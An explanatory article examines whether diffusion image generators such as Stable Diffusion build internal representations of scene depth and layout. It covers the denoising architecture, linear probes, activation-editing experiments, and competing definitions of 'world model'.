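# Whether Scene Structure Inside Image Generators Amounts to a World Model

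## What is the dispute about scenes inside image generators?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Most of the generators in this dispute are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of denoising steps. Their developers train them on flat pictures with captions and give them no three-dimensional models. Yet the pictures they produce tend to look like views of a solid scene, with near objects large and far objects small and partly hidden. Researchers disagree about how this happens, particularly whether the network builds an internal representation of the scene while producing the picture.

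Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) show why the question is hard in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, which reproduces a generated picture containing two chairs. The perspective looks plausible, and a classifier the team had trained to detect fakes from perspective alone classed the picture as a real photograph. A second classifier, given only the outlines of objects and their shadows, classed it as generated. That result depended most on the chairs, whose shadows imply two different light sources.

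*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) examined the internal activations of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. As the model generated an image of a hotel room, the researchers could read the room's layout from these activations by the fifth of fifteen denoising steps, when the image was still mostly noise.

On one interpretation of these facts, the generator has a rough model of the scene, including which surfaces are near or far and where the main object stands, and uses it to determine the colour of each part of the image. The chairs would then suggest that this model includes depth but not the lamp. On the rival interpretation, the network doesn't represent a scene and has only learned many regularities among pixels, patches and words, usually called surface statistics. Examples include grey road under car bodies and a dark smudge beneath most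 things that stand on a floor. A picture that follows enough of these regularities will look like a scene, whether or not anything in the network represents one. On this view, each chair has a shadow because chairs in photographs have shadows, and no part of the computation relates one shadow to the other.

The two readings predict much the same thing for ordinary pictures but differ on unusual ones, such as a car hanging from the roof of a cathedral and lit from below. Few training photographs resemble that, so a generator that depends on remembered co-occurrences would have little relevant data to draw on, whereas one with even a crude representation of surfaces and distances could apply it to the new arrangement. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say the crucial question in such debates is often whether good performance has any chance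 of carrying over to cases unlike the test set, which they also connect to safety and reliability. The dispute also matters for controlling images, since an editor who can find the network's depth representation can try to move an object by changing it.

Researchers still disagree, even though image generators now make better pictures. *WorldAgents* (2026) concludes that two-dimensional image models "encapsulate a grasp of 3D worlds". *SceneHI* (2026), which presents a method for texturing three-dimensional scenes, starts from the premise that such models "lack the holistic 3D understanding" that scenes require. One reason it gives is that the object casting a shadow is often outside the view. That would make shadows hard even for a generator with an excellent model of everything inside the frame, but it does not explain the two chairs, which are both in the picture.

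"Grasp" and "understanding" are too loose to test, and "world model" can be just as loose. In the modest sense that fits this dispute, a world model is an internal representation of the state of a scene that the network computes and uses. Li and colleagues use a definition of this kind, leaving aside the effects of actions. A stricter usage reserves the term for systems that predict how an environment changes when something acts on it. By that standard, according to the survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025), a generator that merely produces pixels is not by itself a world model. The stricter usage settles the matter by definition but leaves open what happens inside the network when it draws a street.

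### From a prompt to pixels

In Stable Diffusion v1, the version that Chen and colleagues studied, a prompt such as "a car in the street" first goes to a text encoder, a separate network that converts it into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. The image network receives the prompt only as these vectors. If they don't encode the difference between a car in a street and a street in a car, no later step can restore it.

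The image network works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, rather than on pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, contains 786,432 numbers, and running a large network over all of them many times takes a lot of computation. To avoid this, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained two smaller networks, an encoder that compresses a picture into a small grid and a decoder that turns the grid back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, which makes 16,384 numbers, or one forty-eighth of the original. The compression discards mostly fine detail that the eye would not register. It keeps the arrangement of the picture, because each position in the grid corresponds to a block of eight by eight pixels.

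Training consists of spoiling latents and teaching the network to identify the damage. Engineers take the latent of a real photograph and mix in random noise:

noisy latent = √a × clean latent + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* runs from nearly 1 (almost no noise) down to nearly 0 (almost all noise). At *a* = 0.25, the mixture contains the clean latent at half strength and the noise at about 0.87. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the text vectors, and it outputs an estimate of the noise. The training score is the squared difference between that estimate and the actual noise. Many newer generators use a variant called flow matching, in which the network learns the direction of travel along a path from noise to picture. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods. The difference matters little for this dispute,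 since both begin with noise and apply one network repeatedly.

To draw the car, the program starts with a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the latent, the program removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network for the next step. Chen and colleagues used fifteen steps. The decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. The same prompt with different starting noise produces a different car in a different street.

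Within one step, the network's layers differ in how far across the picture they reach. A convolution combines each position with its immediate neighbours, commonly in a three-by-three window. On a 64-by-64 grid that window covers 9 of 4,096 positions, so one such layer cannot relate the car to a building across the road. Self-attention compares every position with every other and gives each one a weighted mixture of the contents of all the rest. A network made only of local operations would have trouble keeping two distant shadows consistent. Self-attention could let the network do this, but its presence doesn't show that training has put it to that use.

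The prompt enters through cross-attention, which makes the same kind of comparison between picture and text. Each position in the grid yields a query vector, and each word yields a key and a value. Rombach and colleagues write the layer's computation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The match between a query and a key sets a weight, the weights for each position add up to one, and the position receives a mix of the words' values in those proportions. A position in the middle of the picture may draw mostly on "car" and one near the bottom mostly on "street". Xu and colleagues note that researchers have found such word-to-pixel correspondences in these weights.

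Stable Diffusion v1 arranges its layers as a U-Net, which shrinks the grid in stages from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8 and then expands it again. Direct links carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. On the 8 by 8 grid, a three-by-three window covers 9 of 64 positions, about a seventh of the picture, so even convolution is not very local there.

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its diffusion transformer cuts the latent into square patches, adds a code for each patch's position, and runs self-attention across the whole sequence of patches. A 32-by-32 latent cut into two-by-two patches gives a sequence of 256. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that this design does not explicitly favour neighbouring positions,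 so all the spatial structure must come from the training data.

Mainstream models used U-Nets until about 2023, according to *oboro* (2025), and *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes transformers as having since replaced them in advanced diffusion models. This complicates the evidence from Chen and colleagues, who examined a U-Net. If the depth information they found depends partly on the U-Net's architecture, a newer generator may store it differently or not at all. The change of architecture should matter less if that information comes from the images and the training task.

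### Reading a network's numbers, and changing them

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at an inner layer while it runs. Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers have between 320 and 1,280 activations for each position in the grid. No one assigned meanings to these numbers, and no meaning is obvious from looking at them.

To test whether an image generator's internal activations carry information about depth, a researcher needs something to compare them with. The usual choice is a depth map, which records how far away the surface shown at each pixel is, often only relative to the other pixels. A photographer can measure real distances with a laser, but a generated scene has none to measure, so Chen and colleagues used depth maps estimated by MiDaS, a separate network that estimates depth from a single image.

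Researchers make the comparison with a probe, a simple function trained to predict the depth map from the activations. For example, a layer might have only two activations at each position. At the car's bonnet they are (2, 1), and the distance in the depth map is 3. At a shopfront behind the car they are (5, 2), and the distance is 8. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights 2 and −1 fit both positions, since 2×2 − 1×1 = 3 and 2×5 − 1×2 = 8.

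This fit is not yet evidence, because two adjustable weights can nearly always fit two examples. The probe has to be tested on a position that wasn't used to fit it. If the activations at a lamp post are (4, 3), the probe predicts 2×4 − 1×3 = 5. If the depth map also gives 5 there, and the agreement holds over thousands of further positions in other pictures, then the layer carries depth in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A real probe has hundreds of weights or more, so it may find accidental patterns. Researchers therefore also train probes on the activations of an untrained network, to see how well a probe can do when the network has learned nothing.

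A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. To test that, a researcher can intervene by pausing the generator partway, changing the activations so that the probe's reading changes, and letting the process continue with the same prompt and starting noise. In the toy example, changing the activations from (2, 1) to (4, 0) moves the probe's reading for the bonnet from distance 3 to distance 8, because 2×4 − 1×0 = 8. If the finished picture shows the car farther away, the later computation was using those numbers as depth. If the picture stays the same, the information was present but unused, at least at that layer and step. Chen and colleagues report success with both probing and intervention for depth and for the position of the main object.

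Researchers call structure of this kind emergent because training did not explicitly require it. Stable Diffusion v1 had no depth labels in training, and Chen and colleagues chose not to use version 2 because it incorporated depth. The training score compares one set of noise values with another and contains no term for distance. The training images still held plenty of evidence about depth, because a photograph is a projection of a solid scene, and distance affects the relative size of objects, how they overlap, and how blurred the background is behind a sharply focused face. "Emergent" here also does not mean that the structure appeared suddenly during training, a different sense that Li and colleagues explicitly set aside.

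### Why a product's pictures are indirect evidence

A generator's pictures are an imperfect guide to how well it represents space. *TerraVis* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) scored five recent generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, for violations of real-world plausibility such as impossible anatomy or objects that pass through one another. Models with strong conventional scores could still fail substantially. But on one of the two prompt sets, the open model FLUX.2-dev ranked ahead of both proprietary systems and came first overall, according to both human raters and the automatic score. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because it often draws simpler scenes. Simpler scenes offer fewer chances for error, so a model can score well on them without representing space any better.

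Some systems from 2025 and 2026 use a language model to plan the picture or rewrite the user's prompt, which makes it harder to tell what the image network contributes. "A car in the street" may reach the image network as a request for a red hatchback at the left-hand kerb, with low sun from the right and long shadows falling to the left. If the shadows in the picture are then consistent, that is partly because the prompt specified their direction. A bad rewrite can also introduce a mistake that the image network would not have made on its own. The same problem arises with *WorldAgents*, in which a vision-language model directs the image generator and a two-step verifier checks the results in both two and three dimensions. Because the whole system produces the consistent scenes, it is hard to tell from them how much of the three-dimensional order came from the generator.

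## What would separate a world model from surface statistics?

The dispute is about whether the computation from prompt to pixels passes through a description of the scene that later layers use. Calling the network statistical doesn't settle this, because any depth information inside an image generator came from the statistics of its training pictures. Li and colleagues propose a definition of "passes through" that an experiment can check. It suits the depth experiments on Stable Diffusion well because Viégas and Wattenberg worked on both the definition and the experiments.

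### The definition

The definition starts with a world W, which for a photograph of a street is the street itself. An observation function α turns W into input data X. In this example, α covers the camera and everything that happens to the picture before it reaches the network. The network f turns X into an output Y. Cutting the network at an inner layer splits it into f₁, from the input to the activations Z, and f₂, from the activations to the output.

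A world model M is a simplified description of the world W. The modelling function φ₁ maps W directly to M, and the function g computes the same M from the activations. In Li and colleagues' example, W is a living room, X is the camera input of a robot vacuum cleaner, Y is a set of motor commands, and M is the robot's state on a floor plan.

```
X --f₁--> Z --f₂--> Y
↑         |
α         g
|         ↓
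W --φ₁--> M
```

Z contains a world model if the two routes from W to M give the same answer. Mathematicians then say that the diagram commutes. The equation is φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, with the functions applied from right to left. In the car example, the short route is to measure the distance to the bonnet with a laser, which gives 3. On the long route, the camera takes a picture, the network turns it into activations, and the probe computes 3 from them. If the routes agree for bonnets, lamp posts and shopfronts in many streets, the layer contains a world model whose content is distance.

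Without further limits, almost anything would pass. For example, g could be the sum of the first seven activations, and M whatever values that sum takes. The diagram would then commute by construction, but M would describe nothing of interest. A very powerful g causes a different problem, because if the activations still contain the whole picture, g could rebuild it and estimate the depth itself. Its success would show that the picture contains depth cues and that f₁ has not destroyed them, but it would show very little about what f₁ computes.

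Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The class for g might be linear functions, the value of a single neuron, or two-layer networks with a limited number of neurons. The class for φ₁ is harder to specify because nobody has a mathematical description of a street. They fall back on functions that a person can understand and describe, with human labellers supplying the values where necessary, and they admit that this class is vague.

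Whether a layer contains a world model thus depends on which probes are allowed. Chen and colleagues mention a contemporaneous study by Gyeongnyeon Kim and others, which used nonlinear probes to find depth in a different diffusion model. That result is enough if the probe can be a small nonlinear network, but not if it must be linear.

### Ruling out the trivial cases

The input sometimes already contains the world model that a probe finds in the activations. One variant of Stable Diffusion 2 takes a depth map as an extra input, so finding depth in its activations would not show that it had learned to infer depth. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no simple function of the input gives the same reading as the probe, meaning there is no simple h from X to M with h = g ∘ f₁.

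This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Counts of which words occur near each other already have a roughly linear structure that reflects gender, or the relation between countries and capitals, so finding such structure inside a language model doesn't show that the model built it. Dynamical systems provide a more surprising example. Suppose three numbers describe the state of a system and an instrument records only one quantity. Under mild conditions, seven successive readings are enough to recover a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. A network trained on such readings could therefore appear to have discovered a hidden state that its input already contained.

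A fair comparison between input and activations must also account for their sizes, since a linear function of 1,280 numbers can fit far more than a linear function of four. Li and colleagues suggest a control similar to the untrained network, in which a random function maps the input into a space as large as Z and researchers train the same kind of probe there.

A network's output can also contain a world model. A network trained to estimate depth will represent depth in its inner layers, because the task nearly requires it. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function of the output can reproduce it.

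Neither condition shows that the network uses M. Half of the activations might encode depth while every later layer uses only the other half. The strongest remedy is to require that M alone determine the output, a condition Li and colleagues call *causal completeness*. They think it may be achievable for networks trained on small synthetic tasks, such as clock arithmetic, but do not expect anyone to find a complete world model inside ChatGPT.

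For an ordinary *causal* world model, M only has to determine some aspect A of the output that varies. If h extracts this aspect from the output, the requirement is h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂ from M to A. Their example is a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. It determined the tone of the network's output but not the next character: when the researchers fixed its value at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text.

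Li and colleagues loosen the definition in two further ways that matter for large generators. First, a *local* world model makes the diagram commute only for some subset of worlds, which they speculate is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system. Second, they accept approximate equality, since real networks are rarely exact. They concede that this allows a network to combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, as Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, seems to do. In their view, a network that approximately meets the definition has a world model that explains part of its behaviour. An image generator could therefore use a depth map to place two chairs and a crude heuristic to draw their shadows.

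### Fitting the definition to an image generator

For depth in Stable Diffusion v1, the symbols translate as follows.

| Symbol | General meaning | Depth in Stable Diffusion v1 |
|---|---|---|
| W | World | The scene in the picture, such as a car in a street |
| α | Observation function | For a training photograph: camera, compression and added noise |
| X | Input | Noisy latent, step number and text vectors |
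| Z | Activations | 320 to 1,280 numbers per grid position in a self-attention layer |
| Y | Output | Noise estimate for one step, or the finished picture for a whole run |
| M | World model | Depth map |
| φ₁ | Modelling function | Distance to each visible surface, which MiDaS estimates |
| g | Simple reading of Z | Linear probe |
| A | Aspect of the output | Depth map of the finished picture |

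The translation works well for training photographs. For example, a camera recorded a real street, and engineers then compressed the picture and added noise. A researcher could take photographs with laser-measured depth, add noise to their latents and probe the network's activations. W in the diagram would then be a real scene.

During generation there is no real street. The network starts from random noise and a prompt, and neither is an observation of anything. The natural fix is to define W as the depicted scene, in the sense in which a painting of an invented harbour has a foreground. But facts about a depicted scene depend on the picture, so Chen and colleagues could get their depth maps only from the finished images, which they compared with activations from earlier steps. A successful probe on a photograph would show that the network had detected an existing layout, whereas one at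 an early step of generation shows that the network has largely fixed a layout that does not exist yet. That makes M more like an architect's plan than a surveyor's map. A plan is still a model of a building, but the causal condition becomes more important, because a plan helps explain a building only if someone builds from it.

Using MiDaS also has a drawback. "Distance from the viewpoint" is an idea anyone can understand, as φ₁ requires, but MiDaS's estimates may depend on other things. MiDaS provides both the labels for the probe and the test of whether an intervention has worked. If blur makes MiDaS estimate a greater distance, an edit that only blurs the car will count as moving it away.

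To test the learned condition, one would train the same kind of probe on the noisy latent. The latent has only four numbers at each grid position, so the comparison is uneven, and the randomised network in the study by Chen and colleagues serves as the control of matching size. The text vectors are also part of X. A prompt such as "A car in front of a church" already contains some information about what is near and what is far, which a probe might use. Running one prompt with many different starting noises would help to isolate the prompt's contribution, because the layout changes while the prompt stays the same. The timing of the test also matters, because the latent offers far less depth information at an early step than at the last, when it is almost the finished picture.

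The emergent condition is trickier, because the output of a single step is an estimate of noise. On its own, a map of noise looks like a poor place to find depth. But rearranging the training formula gives

estimated clean latent = (noisy latent − √(1 − a) × noise estimate) / √a

At *a* = 0.25 this is 2 × noisy latent − 1.73 × noise estimate. So at every step, the input and output together give a guess at the finished picture. Early guesses are blurry because training on squared error pushes the network toward an average of all the pictures that the noisy latent might have come from. Even a blurry average may show where the car stands. A strict test of whether the depth representation is emergent would therefore try to read depth from this guess with a simple probe. Chen and colleagues ran a related comparison, probing the network that converts between latents and pixels, and found much weaker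 depth information there. But they fed that network partly denoised latents, which contain noise that the guess leaves out, so their comparison was a less strict test.

Testing the causal condition requires editing the depth map inside the model and checking whether the generated picture changes to match. The test needs a baseline, because the original picture will already match the edited map to some extent. A depth map cannot describe a scene completely, since a red car and a blue car can have identical depth maps.

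Choosing where to intervene is still difficult. In the diagram, everything the output depends on passes through Z, but the activations of one layer in Stable Diffusion are not such a bottleneck. The U-Net's direct links carry information around the layer, the prompt enters at many layers, and the program updates the latent outside the network between steps. If an edit to one layer fails, the unedited information may have reached the picture another way. Li and colleagues discuss the same problem in transformers, where editing several layers works better than editing one. They compare the shared stream of activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. Chen and colleagues accordingly edited several layers over several steps. A positive result from such edits supports a causal role for the network's representation of scene depth, but doesn't locate it in one layer.

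Finally, any finding of this kind is limited to the images studied. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images and kept 617, after removing offensive images, pictures without depth such as black-and-white comic art, and visibly corrupted ones, which made up about a tenth. Leaving out the comics only narrows W. Leaving out the corrupted images matters more, because a failure of the scene representation could have caused the corruption. The exclusion was reasonable, because MiDaS was trained on natural images and its depth maps for distorted objects would be unreliable, but it means the evidence covers only pictures that came out reasonably well.

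### Models that predict, simulate or explain

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave the action-predicting sense of the term an influential modern form, with an agent for a car-racing game. A vision network compressed each frame into a vector z of 32 numbers. A memory network, whose internal state h summarised the past, then estimated

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

which is the probability of each possible next frame given the action a, the current frame and that summary. A small controller chose how to steer, accelerate and brake. With z alone, the controller averaged 632 points over 100 trials, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. With h as well it averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber observe that z captures one moment and has little predictive power. The survey *World Models* by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) gives a general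 version, in which a world model predicts the next state, the next observation and the reward from the current state and an action.

A still-image generator does not meet the action-predicting definition of a world model, because it takes no action as input and predicts no next frame. Its denoising steps all concern a single instant, so they do not simulate a scene changing over time. Even so, the action-predicting definition is not a stricter version of the representational one. Li and colleagues point out that Ha and Schmidhuber's entire "world model" would correspond to the network f in Li and colleagues' diagram, and that such a network need not contain an M. It could predict frames very well without having any internal state that a simple probe could read.

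Recent attempts to clarify the term "world model" don't settle whether it applies to image generators. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts world models into renderers, simulators and planners, and a still-image generator could only be a renderer. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, objects that these labels classify a system's outputs and leave its internal representation undefined. The team's own definition is about state transitions, which excludes still pictures, but the paper also argues that identifying the hidden state of a situation should come first and prediction second. An image generator could at most identify the hidden state.

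*Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) treats being a model as a matter of degree, using the solar system as an example. A printed map can be used to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can also show when the planets will next line up, but not what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because its gears fix the orbits. Answering that question takes a full physical simulation. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, summarizing an essay by Andreas from the previous month, places a look-up table below all of these because it can be used to answer only the questions stored in it.

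A depth map is a map in this sense. It shows whether the car is nearer than the shopfront, and by roughly how much relative to the lamp post, but not where the car will be in a second. Mitchell adds that maps and orreries need a user able to read them, and asks what plays that part inside a brain or a machine. The causal condition suggests that the later layers play it in an image generator. If editing the depth map changes the picture in the matching way, those layers were using it.

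Andreas also wants even a static map to be free of contradictions. His example of a contradiction is a chart of the solar system on which Mercury's range of positions implies that it sometimes collides with Venus. The two chairs with shadows from different light sources contradict each other in much the same way.

Cognitive scientists often use "world model" in a stronger sense, to mean a model of what causes what. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds contain small working models of reality and use them to try out actions. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) presents a more recent version, which combines neural models of language with explicit probabilistic models that support inference. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) illustrates the human ability to reason about causes with a photograph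 of an action that is safe only because there is water below, where a viewer sees at once what would happen without the water.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe what a world model must contain. For a robot at a table with a red and a blue block, the state includes each block's position and colour and the relations between the blocks, such as the red one leaning on the blue one. The model must also predict how an action changes that state. They argue that the ability to generate is not enough. A depth map falls well short because it records only the distance at each pixel. It contains no objects, and any relations would have to be worked out from the distances.

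The word "causal" has two easily confused meanings here. For Li and colleagues, a world model is causal if it affects the network's output, while for Kori and Russo it is causal if it represents causes in the world. Moving a car in an image by editing activations is evidence of a causal model in the first sense, but it gives no reason to think that the network represents what would happen if somebody pushed the car.

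Still pictures do contain some causal structure, however. A lamp causes shadows, a mirror causes a reflection, and a table holds up a vase. A generator could represent these relations without representing time. If it did, editing the lamp's position should change every shadow in the picture, each in its own way. So a still-image generator could meet a limited part of the cognitive-science sense of a world model by representing how one feature of a still scene depends on another.

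Behavioural tests check whether a network's outputs are consistent with a single underlying world, without examining the network's internals. Vafa and colleagues have applied such tests to language models. They can also be applied to image generators, since anyone can check pictures for perspective, shadows and numbers of legs. But Li and colleagues deny that perfect performance would be sufficient to establish a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and calling that table a model of the game seems unhelpful. Similarly, a generator that reproduced a training photograph would get the shadows right without computing anything about light. Poor performance is not decisive either, because a network can have a usable depth map and still draw bad shadows.

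### Does the definition let in too much?

By this definition, the neuron in the review-writing network is a one-number world model of the reviewer's mood. Li and colleagues accept that result and describe their criteria as minimal and relatively weak. The same could easily happen with images. Suppose that one direction in a generator's activations tracks whether the scene is indoors. The prompt "two chairs" doesn't specify this, no simple function of the pixels determines it, and changing the activation along that direction replaces a carpet with a lawn. This one number could count as learned, emergent and causal, but hardly anyone would say that the network had a model of the room.

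The definition is still useful if one always says what M contains. The claim that Stable Diffusion has a world model is almost uninformative, but the claim that it has a causal world model of relative depth is specific and clearly limited. Depth carries much more information than an indoors-or-outdoors label, because it has a separate value for every region of the picture, but much less than a full description of the scene. A depth map describes only the surfaces visible from one viewpoint, so it omits the back of the car, the part of the shopfront hidden behind it, and the position of the sun.

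The definition is also loose about how the network arrives at M. f₁ could compute depth from surface statistics, using rules such as "smooth grey at the bottom of the frame is near". Andreas describes a language-model case in which this worry proved partly justified. He and his colleagues gave language models instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and a linear probe recovered the state of about three-quarters of the beakers, compared with 63% for guessing that nothing had changed. Other researchers then showed that much of the probe's success could come from tracking whether a beaker had appeared as the object of the word "empty". Such shortcuts were almost as accurate as the probe. Andreas doubts that there is a sharp line between a very good model of word relations and a model of the situation.

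If that is right, a network can use surface statistics to fill in a depth map and then use the map to draw the picture. Li and colleagues' definition would count this as a world model, which seems the better answer, because depth worked out from shallow cues is still depth if later layers use it as depth. But the map could still be wrong for the car hanging from the cathedral roof, where the rule about smooth grey surfaces doesn't help. Testing this requires training a probe on ordinary scenes and applying it to strange ones without retraining.

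An intervention is a more demanding test when its consequences differ from object to object. Moving a car and seeing its shadow move too proves little, since cars in photographs nearly always have a dark patch beneath them. But if a low lamp stands between two chairs, their shadows point in opposite directions, and if the lamp moves to the left of both, both shadows point right. A rule that puts a shadow under every chair cannot produce that change, and neither can a rule that gives all shadows in a picture the same direction. If a generator made the change after an edit to a single internal variable, in rooms unlike its training photographs, it would be hard to describe as a collection of surface statistics.

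## Do image generators represent depth and layout, and do they use them?

Chen and colleagues trained probes to find depth and layout in the activations of Stable Diffusion v1.4, then edited those activations to test whether objects in the picture would move. Their results are good evidence that the network determines the layout early in generation and uses it to produce the picture. The evidence about depth is weaker, because nearly all the edits moved objects across the picture rather than towards or away from the viewer.

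### Two targets, two scores

The first target was the division between the main object and its background. Many photographs show a sharp subject against a blurred background, and a network could represent that division without representing finer differences in distance. The labels came from TRACER, a separate network that outlines the most eye-catching object in a picture.

The second target was the depth map, with labels from MiDaS, which gives each pixel a value proportional to the inverse of distance, so nearer surfaces get higher values. On this scale, the gap between surfaces at 2 and 4 metres (1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25) is ten times the gap between surfaces at 20 and 40 metres (0.025). A probe's score therefore depends much more on near surfaces than on distant ones.

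Each image had its own prompt and starting noise. The prompts came from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of captioned pictures that the model's developers had also used to fine-tune it, so most scenes were probably of kinds the model had been trained on. The researchers dropped any picture in which TRACER found no main object, and split the final 617 into 246 for fitting the probes and 371 for testing them.

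Both probes were linear. At each position in a layer's grid, the object probe computed one weighted sum for "object" and another for "background", then chose the label with the larger sum. The researchers then enlarged the grid of labels to the size of the picture. Every position shared the same weights, so a probe could not learn that the bottom of a picture is usually near the viewer unless the activations encoded position. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each of the sixteen self-attention layers at each of the fifteen denoising steps, for a total of 240 probes per target.

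They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two regions overlap:

Dice = 2 × area of overlap / (area of first region + area of second region)

The Dice coefficient runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose TRACER's outline of a car covers 100 grid positions, the probe marks 120, and 90 positions are in both. The coefficient is then (2 × 90)/(100 + 120), or 0.82.

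They scored the depth predictions by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and label across all pixels. Lower is better, and squaring gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have an average of 0.3 but an RMSE of 0.46. Because MiDaS's labels are relative, an RMSE in this experiment is not a distance in metres and is only informative when compared with another RMSE from the same labels.

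### What the probes found

| Activations | Step | Dice (higher is better) | RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 5 of 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Image network | 15 of 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Randomised image network, best result | 15 of 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 5 of 15 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The trained network had half the depth error of the randomised one and nearly three times the overlap. Even coarse layers did well. The RMSE was 0.474 for one layer with a 16-by-16 grid, where each position covers 32 by 32 pixels, and 0.594 for the 8-by-8 layer in the middle of the U-Net.

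Nearly all of the improvement came in the first five steps. In one example, the object probe had already outlined the main object at step 2. Chen and colleagues contrast this with how TRACER and MiDaS performed on the partly denoised pictures. The depth probe could recover the layout of the hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS failed until step 11.

That contrast is not quite fair, because MiDaS was trained on ordinary photographs, whereas the image network was trained on noisy latents and the researchers fitted a new probe for every step. MiDaS failed at step 5, but a suitable estimator might have found depth information in the same noisy picture.

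The autoencoder, which converts between pixels and latents, is a better comparison. The researchers gave it the latents from each step and probed its self-attention layer. At step 5 this probe had a Dice score of 0.15, lower than the randomised image network's score at the end, while the probe on the trained image network scored 0.84. This is evidence that the trained image network meets the learned condition, which requires that no simple function of the input give the same reading. The image network seems to have computed where the object would be, rather than passing on a division that was already easy to read in the latent.

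By step 15 the picture is finished and the autoencoder's object score has risen to 0.71. A good object score at the last step is therefore weak evidence on its own, since a clean latent makes the object fairly easy to find. For depth, however, the autoencoder still has an RMSE of 0.84 at step 15, so the image network holds depth in a much more readable form even when the picture is complete. Some of the information could still come from the prompt, which the autoencoder never receives.

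The researchers also probed the convolutional layers and generally found weaker traces of both targets. Results improved only on the 8-by-8 grid, where a convolution covers much of the image. The researchers suggest that encoding depth requires access to the whole image. The results are consistent with this, but a linear probe can only detect depth that a weighted sum can extract, and a convolutional layer might encode it in another form.

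In most photographs, the ground at the bottom is near and things at the top are far away, so a probe could partly predict depth from position in the frame. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), which probes a network that analyses pictures instead of making them, treats this link as something a probe can exploit even when the network's weights are random. Training may have made position easier to read from Stable Diffusion, in which case part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.47 comes from information about position. Main objects show a similar regularity, since photographers tend to put them near the middle. Predicting the average depth map of the 246 training images for every test image would show how much this matters, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a test. Position is unlikely to explain everything, because the predicted outlines followed details such as limbs and chair legs, which vary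 from picture to picture.

*From Pixels to Pictures*, a student project by Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, obtained similar probe results. It also used 617 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and got a Dice score of 0.85. Its depth probe had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MiDaS, where 1 would mean that both put all the pixels in the same order from near to far. The project added a probe for shading, or how brightly light falls on each surface, which had a rank correlation of 0.62. This is a first sign that the activations carry some information about lighting, but a shading map doesn't give the position of the light source. The project included neither an untrained network for comparison nor any interventions.

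### Moving an object from the inside

To test whether the network uses the information the probes can read from its activations, Chen and colleagues edited those activations during generation. For a picture with a car in the middle, for example, they first shifted TRACER's outline of the car by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and a similar distance vertically, roughly a fifth of the picture's width in each direction. They then reran the generator with the same prompt and starting noise. At each chosen layer, they paused the network before it passed its activations on and compared the probe's reading with the shifted outline.

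The researchers then computed a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each activation would reduce the mismatch. They repeatedly changed the activations in those directions so that the probe's reading moved to the new place, leaving the weights of the probe and the generator unchanged. The network then continued from the altered activations, and the later denoising steps ran as usual.

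To move the object, they edited the self-attention layers in the expanding half of the U-Net during the first five steps. To change depth, they shifted the whole depth map, filled the gap by repeating its edge values, and edited all sixteen self-attention layers during the first three steps. Editing more steps brought no real improvement, and late edits could not effectively move the object. The probes also improved little after step 5, so two rather different methods give about the same time for when the layout becomes fixed.

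Five random shifts for each of the 371 test images gave 1,855 edits per target. The median Dice between the shifted outline and TRACER's outline of the new picture was 0.69. The baseline, which compares the shifted outline with the original picture, was 0.46. When two regions have equal areas, Dice is the share of each that lies inside the other, so about 69% of a typical edited object lay inside the shifted outline, compared with 46% for an object that had not moved. The baseline is high because many main objects are large enough to overlap their old positions after a modest shift.

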